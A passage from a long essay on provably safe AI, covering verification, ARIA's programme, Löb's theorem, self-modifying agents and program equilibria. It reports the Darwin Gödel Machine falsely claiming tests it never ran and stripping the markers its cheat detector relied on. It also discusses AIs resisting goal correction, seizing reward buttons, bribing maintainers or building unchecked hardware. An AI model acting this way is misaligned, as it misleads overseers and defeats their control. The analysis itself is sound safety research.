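|---|---|
| Dafny | 82 per cent |
| Rust | 44 per cent |
| Lean | 27 per cent |

Dafny finds much of the proof automatically, which probably explains part of its lead. AI models have improved since, so these rates are probably out of date. They also measure only how often the AI met a specification people had supplied, not whether the specification was good. Tegmark's group was also working on verifying the messaging app Signal.

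Turning neural networks into verified code is at an earlier stage. In another talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for what it had learned. His team then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He called this a toy example. In his 2025 talk he conjectured that networks will be able to export a larger fraction of their knowledge as they become more intelligent. If so, the method would improve as the need for it grew, but a conjecture is weak assurance when the network might withhold some of its knowledge.

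The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on a programme to develop these ideas. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) reported that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities he wanted.

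The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, that will test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

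ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, though projects from the first round may finish. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies to test its methods. This work is useful, but it is not close to producing a machine that refuses unsafe actions.

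Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains why physical systems are hard to verify. Existing ways to verify an agent while it learns either need an accurate model in advance or don't scale to large problems. Delgrange imagines a warehouse robot that trains in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't demonstrate this approach.

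### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

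Biological safety would be even harder to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a DNA screen that would reject any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or anything else harmful to health. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person requires a simulation of both that covers years of the person's life. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

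One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the real one, since the researchers also suggest narrow checks, such as synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens. Both have a point, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose both the narrow check and the broad one. The narrow check could stop a terrorist from copying smallpox. But a superintelligence could perhaps design a virus that isn't on any list, and stopping that would require the broad check, which nobody knows how to build.

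Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. A model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Any other approach to safety also depends on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Finally, an AI could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that worked, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

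That last argument is the most interesting, but planning an attack and proving safety are different tasks. An attacker needs only one plan whose results it can predict, whereas a proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The accurate model may also exist only inside the AI, where people can't inspect it. The point about other approaches is a good one, though, because anybody who trusts an AI for its good record also relies on an unproved model of how it will behave.

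Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers can often avoid the hardest cases by accepting only programs designed for easy verification, but this doesn't help them specify a vague idea such as harm. Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) takes a more moderate view that seems about right. It argues that formal verification is worth using alongside other methods, but that many papers claim too much for it.

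### Whether the machine matches the proof

Even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser covers only the design. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches that design, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. The same doubt arose over proofs about software agents, and Ammann lists it among the open problems. Attestation helps only if the chip reports accurately.

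Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, and eventually it opens a back door. The attack would work even if the software were flawless. They would prevent it by securing the factory, tracking each chip after it leaves, and designing hardware that is easier to inspect. Dickson thinks real guarantees would require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

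Sensors are another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that use a built-in GPS receiver to run only in permitted places. But GPS works by radio, and a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals. The chip would then run in a prohibited country while still following its contract. Using several different sensors would make this deception harder, and Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes a formal theory of how much confidence such combinations justify.

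The list also includes tamper detection. A chip that erases its keys when it senses an intrusion is useless to a thief, but a vandal can disable it by triggering the erasure. That may be acceptable in a weapon but disastrous in a hospital. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Until those exist, engineers can prove only that a device resists the kinds of attack they have specified, and a steward might invent one they haven't.

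### Which rights a machine can check

The plan could protect some rights much better than others. A limit on machines can secure a right if every breach must involve a machine of the restricted kind and that machine can distinguish a breach from a permitted act using information it can check.

| Right | A limit that machines could check | Breaches that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be killed | An armed drone fires only with two authorised signatures | Poisoning, withheld medicine, or an unlisted virus |
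| Property | A register transfers a house only with its owner's signature | Threats to the owner, or eviction without any transfer |
| Privacy | A camera releases recordings only with a judge's signature | Other cameras, informers, or guesses from other data |
| An honest election | The total equals the number of valid ballots, with one for each voter | Intimidation, or ignoring the result |
| A fair trial | The court publishes its verdict only after both sides have filed evidence | A biased judge, or false evidence |

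Vote counting comes closest to meeting both conditions. If every ballot goes through the official system, a proof can show that the system counted each valid one exactly once. But people want elections so that they can remove their rulers, and a correct count can't force the losers to leave office.

The right not to be killed fails the first condition, because there are many ways to kill people. Restrictions on drones, nuclear weapons and DNA synthesisers would still be very valuable, since they would close off some of the quickest ways to kill millions. The right to a fair trial fails the second condition, because a machine can check that evidence arrived on time but not that the judge considered it honestly.

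Contracts of this kind also block actions rather than compel them. A steward that stopped growing food would pass every check, because it would not be asking to do anything. A contract could require a machine to keep pumping water, and engineers might prove that it would do so while it had power and parts, but somebody would still have to supply those.

### Machines outside the scheme

Even the best contracts restrict only the machines that contain them. If 9,990 of the world's 10,000 suitable DNA synthesisers checked their orders, an attacker would need just one of the other ten. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards and a law requiring makers of powerful hardware to build in the checks. In the earlier talk, Tegmark said that artificial general intelligence without quantitative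 safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

Laws like these depend on someone being able to enforce them. They might work at present, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and governments can inspect their factories. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the checks to the factories, so that they could not produce unrestricted chips. But somebody could build another factory, or use older chips as AI programs became more efficient. ARIA had expected that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It now regards that expectation as false, which is partly why it changed direction.

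A superintelligent steward would be better placed than any smuggler to build hardware outside the scheme. It would need metals, energy and some tools that no contract controlled. It could then run an unrestricted program on that hardware while every restricted chip continued to obey its contract. The same problem would arise if it built a successor, even one that carried a proof.

Somebody would also have to maintain the restricted machines by replacing worn-out parts, inspecting factories, updating the list of viruses and repairing the proof checker. If the steward did this, it could gradually replace the machines that limited it. If humans did it, the steward might be able to deceive or bribe them. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that AI could manipulate small groups through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they want contracts to replace human discretion over the most dangerous actions.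 But a meta-contract would still give somebody the power to change the contracts, much as an upgrade key does for a smart contract.

The proposal's off-switch is more promising. A chip would need regular digital tokens to keep running, and each token would soon expire. If an agency issued tokens every hour, it could stop an AI within about an hour by withholding them. People would keep some enforcement power, and a government could adopt the system well before any AI was beyond control. It would work as long as the agency was free to withhold tokens, people could manage without the AI, and no chips outside the scheme could run it.

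## Whether a guarantee survives an AI that rewrites itself

An agency that issues hourly tokens controls a chip no matter what program the chip runs, but many other guarantees cover only one program. The seL4 proof is about specific C code, and an attestation identifies one set of code and weights. If an AI changes its own code or weights, or builds a successor to replace it, a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one. People could forbid such changes, but a steward that could never improve or repair itself would be much less useful. The alternative is to let the AI make such a change only after it has proved that the change is acceptable.

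### A machine that proves its own rewrites

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. The machine then improves itself like this:

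1. The searcher tries out short programs that construct proofs and candidate rewrites.
2. For each candidate, it looks for a proof that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the present code in place.
3. When it finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine keeps searching for rewrites while it runs its present code, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. A rewrite worth 5 does not qualify if the machine can expect to find one worth 8 tomorrow, after allowing for the delay. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine adopts is the best one available, given its axioms and resources.

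The guarantee concerns utility, so it protects rights only if the utility function does. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever a certain two-bit input arrives. Suppose people sent that input each time the machine respected somebody's rights. A rewrite that helped the machine forge the input would count as an improvement, and the proof that it was an improvement would be valid. Designers could write the rights directly into the utility function, but they would have to define those rights exactly.

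The design also lets a rewrite discard any part of the system. The original searcher can extend a proof only through six instructions, which prevent it from inserting a false step, but a rewrite can remove those instructions too. After the first rewrite, people rely on the first proof having been right about everything that would follow.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but this does not trouble him, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". However, one of the rewrites an AI would most want to make is to replace itself with a faster version that also acts on proofs, and there is a deep reason it may be unable to justify that.

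### Löb's theorem

People who use a formal system usually believe that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this belief the system itself can prove. His theorem applies to any system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

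□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

So a consistent system can vouch for its own proof of *P* only when it can prove *P* anyway.

The argument, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out in symbols, uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that the system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then *P*".

1. Suppose *L* is provable. The system then proves "if *L* is provable, then *P*", because that is what *L* means.
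2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so if *L* is provable, the system can also prove that *L* is provable.
3. From these two results the system can prove *P*. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable.
4. By the assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P*. So if *L* is provable, then *P*.
5. Step 4 is the sentence *L* itself, and the system can carry out all the reasoning that led to it. So *L* is provable.
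6. From steps 4 and 5, *P* follows.

The argument holds for any *P*, so if a system could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", it could prove that 1 = 2.

### Why an agent cannot license its equal

Suppose an AI may act only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Building the successor is itself an action, so the AI needs a proof that it is safe. The attempt goes like this:

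1. Building the successor is safe if everything the successor will do is safe.
2. The AI can't list what the successor will do, because the successor is supposed to think of things that the AI cannot. It knows only that the successor will take an action *b* if T proves Safe(*b*), and not otherwise.
3. The AI must therefore prove, for every action *b*, that if T proves Safe(*b*), then *b* is safe.
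4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(*b*) for every *b*, including poisoning a reservoir.

If T can also prove that poisoning a reservoir is unsafe, T is inconsistent. An AI with a consistent T therefore cannot complete step 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a smaller example. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system it uses itself. When the assistant reports that it has proved *A*, the machine can conclude that *A* is provable but not that *A* is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. It could do this for one theorem, but an AI that had to check every proof its successor produced would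 gain much less from having a successor.

An AI that kept to the rule would stay as it was, so the obstacle would not make it dangerous. The danger comes from its owners, who would see competitors with looser rules pull ahead and be tempted to loosen their own. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed the verification of self-modifying systems as a long-term problem. They thought it unclear whether anyone could overcome the obstacle, or whether other methods of similar strength would also run into it.

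### Running out of levels

A formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axioms about T1, and so on. An AI that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, because T100 includes the axioms that Löb's theorem prevents T99 from proving about itself. That successor can approve one that reasons in T98.

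After 100 rewrites, the AI reasons in T0 and has no weaker level left. At one rewrite a minute, it would reach T0 in an hour and forty minutes. If it started at level one million, it would take just under two years.

Each version might be faster than the last and know more about the world, and T0 may well be strong enough for most practical safety proofs. But the last version could not approve a replacement. This would prevent the further self-improvement that some people fear, but it would also prevent the AI from repairing its own faults, and a steward might have to run for centuries.

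### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed several constructions that avoid the countdown. In one of them, parametric polymorphism, the AI reasons with a placeholder κ instead of a definite level. It proves that its successor is acceptable whatever κ is, and the successor can use the same argument. A reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never discovers anything about κ, so no later version finds that κ has run out, and the agent can always build another like itself.

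These results cover only some kinds of agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that they apply to limited decision procedures such as satisficers, which accept any plan that scores above a threshold. The discussion of parametric polymorphism adds "meliorizers", which look for improvements on a fallback plan. People who wanted a steward to do as much good as possible would be asking for something closer to a maximiser, which looks for the best plan.

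Agents that trust their successors too easily have a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a steward owes a family compensation and must pay it some day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the family gets the money, so it doesn't need to pay now. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about its successor. Nobody ever catches the steward in a contradiction, but it never pays the family. Any way around Löb's theorem has to avoid this problem too.

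Weaver's first repair is simple: the machine may treat "*A* is provable" as being as good a reason to act as *A*. This deals with the assistant's report but fails elsewhere. For example, the machine can show that, for every number *n*, it could prove the statement "*n* does not encode a proof of 1 = 2". But it can't conclude that no number encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own system consistent, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind can't do.

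Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect justification. The machine can always infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but no axiom lets it infer *A* from "*A* is assertible". The enlarged system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and designers could let the machine act on any safety statement it proves assertible. Weaver also shows that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

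This is a real guarantee for people who already trust the original axioms, but someone would have to express the safety of physical actions in arithmetic. The drawback is an odd sort of agent that can act on the assertibility of "the successor is safe" without being able to conclude that the successor is safe. It also cannot assume that every claim about assertibility is either true or false.

Another proposal replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can have consistent beliefs about its own probabilities as long as it doesn't have to know them exactly. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower band around 0.7, but it can't in general be certain that it is exactly 0.7. Their argument shows that such a set of beliefs exists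 but doesn't give a way to compute it. Knowing roughly what it believes also doesn't give the system good reason to trust those beliefs.

Ahrenbach tries to avoid the problem using the logic of knowledge and belief. Löb's argument requires sentences that refer to themselves and an agent that draws conclusions from what it knows, knows every theorem of its logic, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics meet all these conditions and break down as a result, and proposes dropping the last one. The agent's knowledge is still always true and its beliefs still never contradict one another, but it can know something without knowing that it knows it.

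That is a fair description of people, but not of an AI that acts on formal proofs. Step 2 of Löb's argument relied on anybody being able to check a proof mechanically. A designer can't give up mechanical checking without losing what makes proofs useful to a weak party facing a strong one. Ahrenbach's paper is about reflection in general and does not apply its logics to successors.

### One checker that never changes

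A much simpler design avoids the obstacle because the AI never has to trust its successor. Engineers build a small proof checker and connect it so that no machine under the AI's control can act until the checker has accepted a proof that the action is safe. The AI can rewrite everything else, including its planner, its models of the world and its methods of finding proofs, but each new version must still prove to the same checker that each action is safe.

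The reasoning resembles the proof about the bank account. Only one routine can start the motors, and it always runs the checker first, so no action takes place without an accepted proof. This holds for every planner, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, because the argument doesn't depend on anything about the planner. The packet filters were safe for the same reason, since the operating system's check didn't depend on who or what had written them.

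Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because nothing inside the system has to prove that every plan the checker accepts is safe. People outside the system believe this because they have studied the checker and its axioms. The AI may believe it too, but its permission to act doesn't depend on that belief. If a rewrite produces an irrational or malicious planner, the checker should reject its unsafe plans as it would any other planner's.

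A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on self-modifying agents, prefers a similar approach that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI beneath it become very powerful. The commenter thinks it might be easier to prove something useful about such a system, but still thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

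The drawback of this simplicity is that the checker's logic and definition of safety are both fixed. A later version that found better axioms could not use them. Actions that are safe one at a time may also be harmful together. A steward might order copper wire on Monday, rent a workshop on Tuesday and hire an electrician on Wednesday, each time with a valid proof, and end the week with a second control system that has no checker. The definition of safety would have to exclude every such sequence, so it would need a model of how machines are built and what people will do when asked.

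Another difficulty is that the checker itself may have flaws. If somebody had built Lean's official kernel into an unchangeable chip in June 2026, before its developers repaired that summer's soundness bugs, anyone who knew how to exploit those bugs could still get the chip to accept a proof of anything. If people could replace the chip, the guarantee would last only as long as nobody tricked or forced them into installing a worse one. Engineers therefore have to choose between a checker that can't be changed and one that can be repaired but also corrupted. If the logic were simple enough to fit on a few pages, I would expect many of them to choose the unchangeable checker.

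Most importantly, the AI must be unable to replace or bypass the checker. Mathematics does not ensure this, so locks, sensors, guards and chip design would have to, and the AI may be improving faster than they are.

### Rice's theorem and a claim of impossibility

Some researchers think that mathematics rules out lasting guarantees for an AI that rewrites itself. In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI will stay safe. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

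No algorithm can always tell whether a program answers every request. If one could, it could also tell whether any program M eventually finishes. A new program could respond to each request by first running M to the end and then giving an answer. It would answer every request if M finishes and none if M runs for ever, so testing it would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

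In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that assigns each program a replacement. Some rules replace at least one safe program with an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its replacement have the same safety status. If the rule depends only on what programs do, not on their code, then whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it computes. Under a further technical condition, some programs keep their status and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies and no algorithm can decide the question for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer a general intelligence.

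This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, and the preprint's own example is a counterexample to it. In that example, the property is answering every input, and the rewriting rule always produces a program that answers at most one. Anyone who knows that the present program answers every input can therefore be certain that its replacement won't. Only whether the present program has the property is undecidable, and the conclusion takes that as known. Under some other rules, whether the replacement has the property is undecidable even when the present program is known to have it. For instance, a rule could make the new program start by running whatever program the old one names, which may or may not finish. So no single method can predict the outcome of every possible rewriting rule, but this is a weaker claim than the preprint's.

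Even the weaker claim would not matter, because designers don't have to judge arbitrary rewrites. They can accept only those that come with proofs. Similarly, no method can decide for every program whether it finishes, but Necula and Lee knew that all their packet filters would finish because the filters could only jump forwards.

The same approach works for programs that change. Suppose an AI controls a hospital's infusion pump. Its planner proposes a dose, and a final routine reduces anything above 10 milligrams to 10. If rewrites may alter the planner but not the final routine, no version will ever give a dose above 10 milligrams. The proof takes two lines and holds for all future planners, however much their behaviour changes. (It does not stop a planner from giving 10 milligrams every minute, so the hospital would want a second limit.)

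Gumbau Mezquita concedes most of this. The theorem does not apply if designers restrict rewrites to a suitable set of permitted changes, though the AI then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an AI could stop after each rewrite and wait for a new proof, but objects that it would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long and would be out of service during each check. Losing some safe actions is unavoidable and could be serious. The downtime looks easier to avoid, since the old version can keep working while the checker examines the new one.

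In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI will miss some violations, that one as strong as the AI is itself a general intelligence nobody can certify, and that adding more supervisors only moves the problem up a level. This is a reasonable worry about plans to have AI systems judge one another's behaviour, but it applies less to proof checking. The 300-line Metamath checker could examine a superintelligence's proof as easily as a student's, because it does not have to predict what the prover will do.

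Rice's theorem therefore barely changes the case for an unchanging checker. Designers can have lasting proofs of narrow limits on systems built to allow such proofs, but they can't expect a general procedure to determine whether an arbitrary AI that has already rewritten itself many times is safe.

### Whether the agent wants to keep the limit

Even if an AI could prove that its successor would respect people's rights, it would still have to want such a successor. Omohundro, who with Tegmark published a plan for provable contracts in 2023, argued in 2008 that a goal-directed AI would usually try to preserve its goals. It judges every plan by its current goals, and a successor with different goals would probably do less to achieve them.

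The earlier game shows the difference between valuing a right and merely being held to it. In that game, the AI got 3 for honouring the rights and 5 for violating them. An AI that cares about the rights might instead rate a violation at 1. If it considers a rewrite that would remove this concern, it will reject it. The new version would violate the rights and rate the result at 5, but the present version makes the decision, and it rates that result at 1, below the 3 it gets from honouring them. It would still reject the rewrite if it became a thousand times more capable.

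Now suppose an AI values a violation at 5, but a device it cannot switch off holds it to 3. Removing the device is worth 2 to the AI. If the effort and risk of removal amount to 4, it leaves the device alone. If a few rewrites make it so capable that the effort and risk fall to 1, it removes the device and gains 1 overall. The people who rely on the device have to keep that total above 2 forever, even as the AI's rewrites keep lowering it. They might see no change in the AI's behavior until removal became worthwhile.

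Many proposed limits are of this second kind, even when engineers build them into the AI's own decision procedure. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of searching for the best one. This limits how badly mistaken scores can mislead them. If the scores in the whole set are too high by 0.01 on average, those of the chosen actions are too high by at most 1 on average. But a quantilizer still aims for high scores, and the restriction applies only to how it chooses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to give its successor the same restriction.

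Whether a guarantee survives also depends on what exactly the AI values. Demski and Garrabrant describe an AI that receives a reward whenever its programmers press a button. The AI would get the most reward by taking control of the button. Putting the button in a protected box would not help, since an AI that wants a high reading from the box has a reason to break into it. Similarly, an AI that valued a proof checker's approval would have a reason to tamper with the checker. But an AI that valued the rights themselves would want the checker to be accurate, because a broken one might let it harm people by mistake.

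Omohundro's argument implies that an AI would defend bad goals as firmly as good ones, so it is encouraging only for people who can give an AI the right values. Russell and colleagues make the same point, writing that a system pursuing a given task "would rationally avoid" being repurposed, deactivated or substantially altered. If people defined a right slightly wrongly, the AI might prevent them from correcting the definition. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction. Corrigibility conflicts with permanence, because an AI that lets its makers change its goals can keep a promise only as long as its makers, or whoever has taken their place, want it to.

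Even an AI that sincerely tries to pass on its respect for property or elections might fail. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an AI that cannot write out exactly what it wants will find it hard to guarantee that its successor wants the same. This applies to any AI whose goals are spread across billions of weights that neither it nor anybody else can read. If each rewrite carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing the AI's respect for property or elections, the chance of that respect lasting through a million rewrites would be about 37 per cent.

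An AI that understood this might refuse most rewrites, or work hard to prove the few it allowed. The AI itself would then have a use for the mathematics of the last few pages. Proofs seem more promising as a way to help a well-meaning steward avoid accidents than as a way to restrain a hostile one.

### Tests in place of proofs

Current self-improving systems do not prove that their rewrites are safe or even useful. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews recent examples and finds that practical systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

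Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It took its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaced the proof with natural selection. It is a programming assistant built around a language model, and it proposes changes to its own code, such as better tools for editing files, while the model's weights stay the same. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems, and versions that still work join an archive from which later versions descend. Its developers reported that its score on one set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

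Later systems choose between versions in more elaborate ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do in the long run, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve together with the agents. Changing the evaluators may help the system learn, but it would protect a right poorly, because nobody could be sure that the last evaluator still tested for what the first one did.

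Developers had good reasons to abandon proofs for tests. Nobody can specify "a better programming assistant" precisely enough for a proof checker, and nobody knows how to prove much about the language model inside one. Tests are quick and measure something people want. They also leave developers with some control, because the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria, as Zhang and colleagues note.

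A program that keeps changing can pass every test at every stage and still be faulty. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs in which version *t* behaves correctly on inputs 0 to *t* and wrongly on every larger input. Testers who try inputs 0 to *t* at each stage never find a fault, even though they add a test every time the program changes. Such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI that knew which tests its developers used could behave in much the same way on purpose.

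A milder case has already occurred, with no long-term plan behind it. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run, so its developers had it try to fix the problem. The selection process rewarded high scores from the code that detected false claims, and some versions got those scores by removing the markers that the code relied on. The developers discovered this because they could read the changes, and they ran the experiments in isolated environments.

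An unchanging checker could already restrict systems like this one, whether proof, evolution or luck produced the planner. Developers could still require a system that rewrites its own tools every hour to prove that it will write only to certain folders. The proofs would be short, and a small program outside the system could check them. The developers would have to keep that program, and the detector, on a machine that the system could not edit.

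## Agents that can read each other's source code

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine caught it cheating because they could read its code. AI systems might likewise read one another's code before agreeing to anything, and game theorists have worked out what such systems could achieve if they read the code perfectly. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first player's payoff comes first in each box.

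| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection, but this is impossible in a single round.

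In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then makes the move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither player switches, and they cooperate in a single round without a court or any prospect of meeting again.

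The drawback is that the two agents' source code must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with one extra comment. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, but the original still defects against the copy. Two companies that independently wrote equally honest AI systems would get no benefit from this method.

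### Programs that search for proofs

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) presented a more flexible method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because no proof of that program's cooperation exists.

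Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Without such proofs, both would defect. Their cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, the same result that stopped an AI from approving its equal as a successor. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true.
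2. Likewise, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
3. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, each half is provable separately, so by the first two steps both are true.
4. The programs' logic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B*". By Löb's theorem, it then proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text, or even to be written in the same programming language. It also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

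FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows each program's scores.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy |
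|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matcher | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot is an uncomfortable model for a steward because it cooperates with programs that would punish it for defecting and takes advantage of those that wouldn't.

Programs can also run one another instead of searching for proofs. Two programs that each began by simulating the other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) considers programs that sometimes act without simulating. If each program skips the simulation and cooperates 5 per cent of the time, a chain of simulations ends after about twenty layers on average, but a defector can exploit such a program in those cases. These programs are more robust than the copy-matcher, but they can't sustain every bargain that program equilibrium allows in principle.

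### The condition for a bargain

According to a result called the folk theorem, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that are possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could get against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must get at least 1, because the worst its opponent can do is defect, and its best response is to defect too, which gives it 1.

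The bargain need not be fair. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. The first gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4, but 1.2 is still better than the 1 the first player would get if the agreement broke down. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if both programs always defect, neither player can gain by changing its own program alone.

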